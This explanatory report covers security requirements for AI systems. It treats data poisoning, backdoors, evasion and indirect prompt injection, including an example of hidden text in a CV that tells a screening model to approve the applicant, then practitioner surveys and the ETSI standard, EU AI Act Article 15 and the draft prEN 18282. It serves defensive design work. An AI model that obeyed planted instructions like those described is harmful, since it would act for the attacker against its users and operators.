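# Security requirements in the design of AI systems, and what attackers can corrupt when they are missing

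## What a security requirement is and which parts of an AI system it protects

A security requirement is a stated property that a system must keep even when someone deliberately attacks it. Engineers have written them for shared computers since at least the 1970s. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need them for much the same reason: people depend on what the system does, and someone else would gain if it did something different. Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, produces models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. These models filter spam, monitor networks for intruders and remove violent images from websites, and some now browse the web and run commands for users.

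A functional requirement states what the system should do under the conditions its designers expect. An example is "95% accurate on the test set." The test set is a collection of examples that the developers held back from training, and nobody chose them to fool the model. An opponent can keep searching for inputs that do fool it, whether from the remaining 5% or unlike anything in the test set, and may need only one. The accuracy figure doesn't measure how likely that search is to succeed. A security requirement for the same model would name the opponent and what must hold, for instance that no ordinary user can get another person's account deleted, whatever text or picture that user uploads.

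It is hard to show that a system meets requirements of this sort. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic explanation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). In its first section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, they call preventing all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement" and say that proving it requires showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. A design mistake that opens an improper path goes unnoticed in ordinary use, because ordinary users do not try such paths. A system can pass all its functional tests and still have such a path.

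Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) offered eight design principles instead of a proof. Least privilege means giving each program and user only the permissions that the task needs. Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. Fail-safe defaults mean refusing access unless a rule grants it, so mistakes tend to show up as refusals that people complain about. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

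### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Saltzer and Schroeder also sorted violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use. These violations break the properties that security engineers now call confidentiality, integrity and availability. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* applies these properties to an image-sharing site that tries to keep out images that depict or call for violence. An image classifier checks each picture, and a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, analyses any words in it.

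On such a site, confidentiality includes keeping users from recovering the forbidden pictures in the training data, because those pictures may contain private information about harassment victims. An attacker can break availability by flooding the service with uploads so that violent posts stay up longer. Integrity requires that only the authorized team can replace the model in production, that users cannot edit the language model's instructions, and that words hidden in a picture cannot make that model delete accounts.

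The main subject from here on is integrity, which means that nobody has altered or steered the data, the model or the output without authority. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an integrity violation as an attack that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce what the attacker wants. Such attacks are hard to notice because the system keeps running. A moderation model that passes one particular kind of picture may not draw attention as quickly as a crashed server does.

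The properties can overlap. An attacker who corrupts the moderation model until it flags almost everything has altered the model without authority, but *Security and Privacy* treats the result as a loss of availability because the site no longer has a usable filter. For a designer, having a requirement that rules out this outcome matters more than how the outcome is classified.

### One prediction, from data to action

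A single picture uploaded to that site passes through or depends on the four places an attacker might want to reach: the data, the algorithm, the hosting platform and the downstream systems.

The first part an attacker can corrupt is the training data, which the developers collect long before a user uploads a picture. The data are pictures labeled as violent or harmless. Some pictures may come from public datasets, and some labels from paid strangers or from the site's users, who press a button to report a post. An attacker can corrupt any of these sources without breaking into the system, for example by contributing to a public dataset, or by reporting harmless pictures as violent and waiting for the developers to train the next version on those reports. The same concern applies to documents that a model looks up when it answers a question.

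Training turns the labelled pictures into a model. "Algorithm" here covers both the training procedure and the model it produces. Someone who can modify the training code, or a library it relies on, can change the model without altering the pictures. A supplier can too, since many developers start from a model that another organisation trained. Once the model is in service, an attacker who cannot change it may still craft a picture that it misclassifies.

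The hosting platform is the software, hardware and services that store, train and run the model. An intruder there can replace the model file, rewrite the language model's instructions or alter a verdict after the model has produced it. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That is reasonable when classifying the literature, but a system's design should cover the model and platform together, because a sound model on a compromised server still delivers corrupted output.

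Finally, a downstream system acts on the prediction. This can be any program, device or person, such as the program that takes the post down or the moderator who reviews it. How much harm a wrong output causes depends largely on what the downstream system does with it. Fooling a model that can only mark pictures for review wastes a moderator's time or lets a bad picture through, while fooling one whose output can delete accounts can make people lose their accounts. Vassilev and colleagues point to applications that build a command from a model's output and execute it without human supervision.

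### How AI systems differ from ordinary software

All four places exist in ordinary software too, and much of the older security practice also applies to AI systems, though it applies less well to the model itself.

A programmer writes ordinary software down, and a reviewer can read it. Saltzer and Schroeder counted on that. They wanted protection mechanisms small and simple so that people could inspect them line by line. A learned model has no such lines. In the usual case, training searches a family of candidate functions for the function *f* that makes the total error

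Σ ℓ(*f*(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where each xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is its label and ℓ measures how wrong the answer is. Every training example is one term in the sum, so anyone who can add examples has some influence on *f*. What comes out is a large set of numbers, and reading them does not reveal which example is responsible for which behaviour.

There is also often no full specification to check against. The site's owners turned to examples because they cannot write out, pixel by pixel, what makes a picture violent. The model learns an approximation of the boundary they had in mind, and wherever the two boundaries differ, anyone who looks can find inputs that the model gets wrong. *Security and Privacy* defines this search as finding, for a given input x, a change δ small enough that people barely perceive it and for which *f*(x + δ) is the output the attacker wants. More data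 and better training reduce the differences between the two boundaries but do not eliminate them.

The missing specification also limits what anyone can prove about security. Cryptographers can prove that certain algorithms are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report that no such information-theoretic proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and said it supports securing these systems through continuous monitoring and updating.

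Language models add a difficulty because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page as a single run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, does not dispute the surface resemblance but thinks the comparison dangerous because the same fix is not available for language models. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation and end the problem. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and has no underlying separation to enforce. The argument from the mechanism is strong, and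 if it is right, the model alone probably cannot meet a requirement that it never obey a planted instruction. The designer has to place requirements on the surrounding system instead.

### From an early question to a classification of attacks

Researchers worried about hostile training data well before language models. In 1993, Kearns and Li proved that a learner that must keep its error rate to ε can, in general, tolerate an attacker only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples. A stricter functional requirement therefore lowers the share of bad data the system can tolerate, from about 9% when the allowed error rate is 10% to just under 1% when it is 1%.

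In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) treated security as a general question about learning systems. Their running example was an intrusion detector, a program that learns to tell normal network traffic from break-ins. They classified attacks by whether the attacker influences training or only probes the trained system, whether the attack targets particular inputs or any that will do, and whether it breaks integrity or availability. They used "integrity" more narrowly than is usual now, for attacks in which the detector passes intrusions as normal. An availability attack causes so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the administrators may switch the detector off.

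In the 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues also worked out one case exactly. Their detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data, treats everything inside as normal, and retrains on whatever it has accepted. If it starts with N legitimate points and every later point comes from an attacker who knows the whole system, the attacker needs at least N(e^D − 1) points to move the centre by D radii. With 1,000 legitimate points, that is roughly 1,700 for one radius and 6,400 for two. This exponential growth offers limited reassurance, because they chose the detector for being possible to analyse and said it did not represent the state of the art. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, published two years later by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, much of the same Berkeley group, describes an attack that made a real spam filter useless with access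 to 1% of its training messages. In a follow-up to the 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues asked how to determine whether a learning system "satisfies requirements for secure learning", which is close to the question a designer or auditor faces today.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy builds on this work and provides a convenient common vocabulary. It separates predictive systems, such as the image classifier, from generative ones, such as the language model, then classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. A threat model, the written account of who might attack a system and how, needs to state the same three things about the attacker.

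Attackers aim to break a system's availability, integrity or privacy (NIST's preferred word for confidentiality in this field). For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, getting around the owner's restrictions on how a model is used. An attacker's access, which they call "capability", ranges from sending queries like any customer to controlling the training data, source code or model parameters. An attacker may also control outside resources, such as web pages, that a generative system takes in while it runs.

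Four kinds of attack on integrity recur throughout the field. Data poisoning places malicious material in the data that a model learns from or looks up, such as false documents planted in a collection it consults. NIST uses the term only for attacks during training. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, so a model with a backdoor can do well on every ordinary test. Evasion uses a specially crafted input to cause a wrong output without changing the model. Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a job applicant with no access to the screening system hides text in a CV that tells the model screening applications to approve it.

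| Attack | What the attacker typically controls | Does the model itself change? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Some of the training data, or documents that the model looks up | Yes, if the material enters training |
| Backdoor | Training data and later inputs; alternatively the training code or the model | Yes |
| Evasion | The input at the moment of use | No |
| Indirect prompt injection | A web page, document or message that the system takes in | No |

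An attacker's knowledge of a system varies separately from their access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. Evaluators still study white-box attacks because they expose the worst case. White-box attacks also include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested and so test it harder than attacks designed without that knowledge.

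On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2025 edition of the classification. The draft focuses on agents, which are systems where a model's output triggers further actions and the results return to the model as new input. Comments are open until 18 December 2026, and the 2025 edition remains the final version for now.

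## How often security is left out of AI design, and why

Since 2020, several research groups have studied how many designers of AI systems plan for attacks. Their samples are small and overrepresent Europe and North America. Most participants volunteered, so the percentages may not be representative of the industry.

### How many organisations secure their models

For one of the first studies, Microsoft's *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations. At each one, they spoke to the developer who built the models and the person who secured the infrastructure. When asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems, three organisations said yes, 22 said no, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. They write in the introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, which matches these answers only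 if the three non-answers count as "no".

All 28 organisations told the interviewers that AI security mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Twenty-two worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, where one would expect more attention to security than elsewhere. The sample contained no start-ups, and all eight authors worked for Microsoft, which sells machine learning as a cloud service. The interviews also predate the spread of large language models, so they are best read as a historical baseline.

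For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at small European companies, including start-ups. Two multinationals had refused to take part after internal risk assessments. Of the 14 interviewees who filled in a questionnaire about what their company checked its models for, 13 named performance and six named security.

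More recently, fewer than half of the organisations in McKinsey's 2025 *State of AI* survey were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI, according to the *GenAI Incident Response guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. McKinsey, which runs the survey, is a consulting firm that sells advice on adopting AI. The share of organisations that assess a system's security before release may be lower, because that is a stricter standard than "working to reduce risks". The survey question differs too much from the one Kumar and colleagues asked for the two results to show a trend.

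Security is often missing from the documentation of AI systems as well. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews the literature on Model Cards, Datasheets for Datasets and similar templates, which developers use to describe a model or dataset to others. The existing standards do not cover security, so a developer can complete a template without stating what attacks the model must withstand. Many developers don't fill in the templates anyway. In a 2022 study that Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had anything under risks and limitations.

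### What the people who build models know

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues surveyed individuals instead of organisations for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021). Of the 1,471 people who opened the online questionnaire in 2020, 94 finished it, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. The questionnaire named and briefly explained four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and 24% of respondents had heard of none of them.

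About 65% of respondents called securing their models important or very important, but they knew no more about attacks and defences than the rest. This knowledge had no detectable link to formal education, but it correlated moderately (0.36) with years of working with machine learning. Up to half of the respondents had used familiar measures such as access control, while only a few had used defences specific to machine learning. The respondent whose words gave the paper its title offered the reasonable excuse that the systems were mainly for research, not production.

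German federal and state ministries partly funded the study. Boenisch and colleagues did not pay participants and acknowledged that people already interested in security might be over-represented. If so, awareness among all practitioners was probably lower than the study found.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Those who had studied or worked in security worried more about attacks on machine learning. A background in machine learning had no statistically significant link to concern, although work experience in the field came close (p = 0.056, where the usual cut-off is 0.05). With so few people, this difference between the two backgrounds could easily disappear in a larger sample. The researchers also recruited partly at a 2023 conference, so some answers may date from then.

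The same paper describes two hacking exercises that the researchers built for 15 students who were security enthusiasts. Nine had learned about attacking websites from such exercises, and one had learned about attacking machine learning from them. After trying the new exercises, more of the students agreed that machine learning and security were connected than before.

### The reasons practitioners give

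Many practitioners think attacks on AI systems are unlikely. One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", and said that attacks on machine learning looked futuristic. (Spearphishing means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person.) Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, found the same attitude among 139 practitioners. Half rated the chance of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17% rated it high or very high. Those who explained why poisoning was irrelevant to them most often wrote that outsiders could not reach their data. Others wrote that the attack did not fit their use of AI, or doubted that anyone would bother.

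Some of these are good reasons. A company that gathers its data in its own clinical studies has less to fear from outsiders than one that collects it from the web. But people can overestimate how closed their data are. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 271 practitioners, 71.6% of whom said that no third party could access their training data. Of these, at least four in ten took some of it from public sources, where somebody could have altered it beforehand. Insiders can also corrupt closed data. One respondent to the 2022 survey reported that employees of a partner firm who labelled the training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

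Practitioners also pass responsibility for security to their suppliers. Ten of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft study used machine learning as a service, and one respondent said they "expect them to provide these robust algorithms and platforms". A respondent in the study by Boenisch and colleagues, who trained models and stored data with Google and Amazon, hoped the companies' default security was enough. A provider can protect its servers, but it usually cannot tell which of a customer's training examples are false.

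Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts also trusted software libraries. They expected the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch, which are free toolkits for building models, to be secure against attack already. The analysts may have reasoned that large companies test the ordinary software they publish. But even a bug-free library will train a model on poisoned data if a developer supplies it. This trust matters because most developers depend on other people's work. In the 2023 survey, 88.8% of respondents used open-source code and 48.1% adapted models that a third party had trained. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning and none chose the supply chain, although the published votes total 29 for 28 organisations. Each organisation could name only one attack, so some may still have worried about suppliers.

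Several of Boenisch and colleagues' respondents left security to their company's IT department or a security team, and some said that whoever deployed the model also secured it. In companies of various sizes, nobody was responsible. Leaving security to another team is risky when the two teams understand it differently. Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners often mixed up attacks on machine learning with unrelated threats, for example by going from evasion to cryptographic keys in the same sentence. The security team may then protect the servers and assume that the data scientists have secured the model.

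The expected drawbacks of security also play a part. About two thirds of Kakkad and colleagues' respondents thought security practices would mainly affect a model's accuracy, which is how others usually judge its developers.

Knowing about security may not be enough to change a design. In the 2023 survey, respondents' knowledge of AI security had no detectable relation to how much access their systems gave outsiders, though the test used a strict threshold and could have missed a weak relation. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend instead on the business model, the application or the industry. If so, companies often decide who can reach a model before anyone asks what an attacker could do with that access.

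### Attacks that practitioners have seen

Practitioners report few attacks, which makes these attitudes harder to criticise. In the 2022 survey, 24 of the 139 respondents (17.3%) had seen someone circumvent an AI system. When Grosse and colleagues asked for descriptions, only five respondents described attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Two of the evasion reports concerned recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Six other replies described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The remaining nine were too vague to classify.

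Such low numbers could mean that attacks are rare or that few people notice them. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on machine learning, and an organisation that cannot detect attacks would report few even if they were common. Surveys of practitioners cannot show which explanation is right.

Collections of incidents avoid some of this problem because they start from known cases. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier and newly gathered reports into a set of 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because organisations had not followed established good practice in security and privacy. The researchers thought access control might help against direct attacks on the AI, but they found little scientific work on what good practice would be for such attacks.

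Thirty-two cases are too few to estimate how often attacks happen, and published reports often omit details of the company and application that would help explain the attacker's motive. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, called for organisations to start collecting and sharing such incidents now. The finding about ordinary practice is still useful to a designer, because it means well-known measures could probably have prevented many of the known failures. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly argues that security for now depends largely on conventional measures such as sound software and well-built networks, because defences specific to machine learning often fail soon after publication.

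### Whether academic attacks are realistic

Researchers disagree about how much their attacks matter outside the laboratory. Many published evasion attacks use the model's gradient, which shows how to change each part of an input to push the model towards a wrong answer. An attacker needs the model's internal parameters to compute the gradient exactly, and most companies do not publish them.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that criminals use gradients or the small crafted changes known as adversarial examples. They found no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. A cybersecurity company then gave them data from a working phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022 the detector had given uncertain results for about 9,000 pages.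 Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the researchers found decades-old tricks in a small subset of the rest.

They also argue that researchers attack the wrong target. Facebook's spam detection, for example, passes events through several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the top four security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 78 considered only deep learning and three gave a cost in money. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works, so a paper that ignores cost is little help in predicting which method they will choose.

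Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence on whether real attackers compute gradients is suggestive but has gaps. The phishing sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so a crafted page that fooled it completely would have passed as harmless and never reached the analysts. The incident database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. At the end of their presentation, the researchers ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

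Other work supports parts of the objection. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already questioned whether the standard research test applies to real deployments. That test measures the share of altered test examples that a network still classifies correctly. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a list kept by the US non-profit MITRE. In some, the attack would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

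*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* challenges papers that report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacks do worse against live cloud services, and the paper attributes the difference to common mistakes in the experiments. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical in network intrusion detection because outsiders cannot query the detector and the features of network traffic constrain one another. It argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

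The models are still vulnerable. At a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and relied only on its members' knowledge of phishing. Criminals may avoid gradient-based attacks because easier methods already work.

The best available test of the objection is the 2023 survey of 271 practitioners, in which Grosse and colleagues asked what third parties could reach and compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks. All six types of attack they studied were possible in at least some respondents' systems, but researchers were often "too generous with the attacker". Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access to the model and inputs that white-box evasion needs, while 34.6% gave enough for black-box evasion.

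In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared, the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, and most of the others took less or considerably more. Even this comparison may overstate what an attacker can do, since nobody controls everything a company downloads. Some attacks need to alter less of the data, such as the Berkeley group's attack on a spam filter. Grosse and colleagues cite several on image models and similar systems that need less than 3% of the training data.

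The mismatch is clearest in the number of queries an attacker can send.

| Queries | Black-box evasion attacks that need this many (of 11) | Respondents whose systems allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with a higher limit or no limit, and about 24% of respondents described such systems. The table therefore does not show that most published attacks suit only about 5% of systems. The objection is right about typical access, but it does not justify ignoring the attacks when designing a system.

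The survey probably understates some risks. It recorded the access that practitioners knew they had granted, but an intruder or a dishonest employee may have more. An attacker can also use gradients from their own model to craft an input that sometimes works on the target, without any access to the target's parameters. This may be easier when a company has adapted a public model that the attacker can also download.

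The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about applications built on language models. The dispute over gradients matters less for these applications, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or CV that the system will read, without needing gradients or a query allowance.

Grosse and colleagues advise researchers not to assume unlimited queries in their assessments, because a system's owner can easily add a limit. But the owner can also easily remove it, so if a system is safe from an attack only because outsiders can send few queries, the design should state that limit as a requirement. Whoever later changes the setting will then know that the system's safety from that attack depends on it.

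## What standards and laws require of designers

Designers can start from several published sets of rules for building security into a system. The main binding one in Europe is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk and does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The standards and codes are voluntary, although a customer can bind a supplier to one by writing it into a contract.

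### The ETSI baseline

The broadest voluntary text is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European Standard EN 304 223 from ETSI, a standards organisation that began in telecommunications. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but companies do not have to follow it.

The standard grew out of a British code. The UK government consulted on a code of practice for the cyber security of AI in 2024 and published the code, which is also voluntary, in January 2025. According to Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop*, ETSI based a technical specification on that consultation. ETSI turned the specification into a full standard in December 2025, and the standard's definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code". In January 2026, Wired-Gov, a site that carries UK government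 announcements, reported that the UK would soon update its code to match ETSI's text.

The ETSI standard has 13 principles in five phases, with 72 numbered provisions under them. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An organisation that claims to conform has to meet every requirement that applies to it but may skip recommendations.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
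|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1 awareness of threats; 2 security as well as function; 3 threats and risks; 4 human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5 assets; 6 infrastructure; 7 supply chain; 8 documentation; 9 testing | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10 communication with users | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11 updates; 12 monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13 disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

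The choice between "shall" (a requirement) and "should" (a recommendation) can matter a good deal. Operators "shall" log what the system and its users do but only "should" analyse the logs, so an operator whose staff never look at them could still conform. Operators also "shall" have a recovery plan but only "should" make sure they can restore a known good state, meaning a trusted saved version of the data, model and settings.

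ETSI assigns most duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure and maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles, so an image-sharing site that trains and runs its own filter is both a developer and a system operator. The maintainer of a public dataset the site trains on may count as a data custodian but may not have heard of the standard, so the site can't assume that the maintainer follows it.

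### Security as well as function

Under Principle 2, developers and operators should design for security as well as functionality and performance. Anyone deciding whether to create a system has to write down the business problem, the security risks and the planned mitigations. That would be a change for many of the companies Bieringer and colleagues studied, which checked their models for performance but not for security.

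Under the same principle, developers must keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts. Anyone who uses an external component must assess its AI-specific risks, and the system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. An organisation that works with an outside provider must carry out due diligence, but ensuring that the provider follows the standard is only recommended. This is a weak point because many practitioners leave security to their suppliers.

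Provision 5.1.2-2 is the closest to a security requirement in the sense used so far. It requires developers and operators to design and implement their systems so that the systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure".

### Threats, and the risk that remains

Principle 3 requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage risks, and to repeat this whenever a setting is added or changed. For example, raising the number of queries that outsiders may send would mean reassessing the risk of evasion attacks. Developers must also manage the risk from unneeded functions, such as image input in a model that will only read text. If developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the end-users.

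ETSI recommends that threat models address attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and two attacks that extract information about the training data. The introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but none of the provisions do. The definition of data poisoning covers only training datasets, not documents that a model looks up. The examples are not a complete list, but a team that worked only from them would overlook instructions planted in a web page or a CV.

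In the last provision of Principle 3, ETSI acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls. It does not say higher than what, but the comparison is probably with ordinary software. If "withstand" is read literally, a system fails Principle 2 after one successful attack, and nobody can currently promise that a model will never fall to one. Principle 3 also lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls. In practice, then, "withstand" probably means withstanding attacks to a degree that the operator finds acceptable.

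The ETSI standard does not specify how well a system must withstand attack. It doesn't describe the attacker, limit how often an attack may succeed, or provide a test for deciding whether a system is resistant enough. Principle 9 requires security testing before release and recommends independent testers, but it leaves the choice of tests to them. One company might try a hundred random alterations of its inputs while another gives specialists full access to the model and a month to break it, and both could report that their systems withstood attack.

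A companion document on conformance assessment, TS 104 216, might close this gap, but Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. ETSI describes it in a single line as guidance on evaluating and validating systems against the provisions. That could mean running attacks against a system or only inspecting its documents, and inspecting documents would not show whether the system withstands attacks.

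In the same month, ETSI (2026) released TS 104 008, which is easy to confuse with the companion. It sets out a method for automated, continuous checks of quality, safety, transparency and security in systems that change through updates and retraining. These checks can show when a system stops meeting its criteria, but someone still has to set the criteria for resisting attacks.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

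The EU's requirement is law, but its wording is almost as open. Under paragraph 5 of the article, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives in full, high-risk systems must hold up when "unauthorised third parties" try to exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack:

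- manipulation of the training data (data poisoning)
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)
- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion)
- attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws

Model poisoning matters to the many developers who adapt someone else's model. Indirect prompt injection is not named here either, although a planted instruction can reasonably count as an input designed to make the model err. It is less clear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes insiders. A labeller who has permission to edit the training data and sabotages it may not be one, but the later wording on data poisoning is not limited to attacks by unauthorised third parties.

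The Act treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, and paragraph 5 covers attacks under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. A provider who cites a robustness score as evidence therefore has to show whether the test included attempts to fool the model. Paragraph 2 asks the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity.

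The duty falls on providers, meaning those who develop a system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. ETSI notes that what it calls "developers" can be providers under the Act, and that what it calls "system operators" can become providers if they change a system. A system is high-risk if it is for a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or some biometric identification, or if it is a safety component in a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. The CV-screening program in David C's example would normally be high-risk, but the image-sharing site's filter probably would not, because Annex III does not list content moderation.

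### When the duty begins

Article 15 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Legislators agreed to the delay because the supporting standards and the national authorities were not ready. Machinery is now covered separately, with equivalent requirements due under the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

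If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting Article 15, as long as the design does not change significantly. A new copy of a hiring tool bought in 2028 might therefore not meet the requirement. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

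The July regulation also adds to the AI Act a shortcut already in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system covered by both laws counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it fulfils the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. This route is at an early stage. The first European standard to support the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

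### The standard meant to support Article 15

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The ETSI baseline does not have this status under the AI Act. *A world first* (2026), an article in ETSI's magazine, describes the baseline as "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions, which is a weaker claim.

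CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards organisations, are writing the intended harmonised standard, prEN 18282. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026, marked on its cover as not yet a European Standard. The German comment period ran until 15 July, according to *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards body, DIN. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had decided that AI Act standards with a positive result at this stage would skip the usual formal vote. Comments would then go into the next version, so providers may have to work for a while with a first edition that still has known faults.

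The draft is much closer to a testing document than the ETSI baseline is. For each attack in Article 15, it has separate clauses on topics such as prevention, detection and response. It counts manipulation of retrieved documents as data poisoning, defines indirect prompt injection and includes a clause on threats to generative models. Its testing chapter covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and acceptance criteria. But the acceptance criteria take up less than a page, so they are probably general principles rather than pass marks for particular kinds of system.

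CEN and CENELEC also write that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This makes the standard workable for very different systems, but much depends on how critically an assessor reads the justification.

### NIST's control overlays

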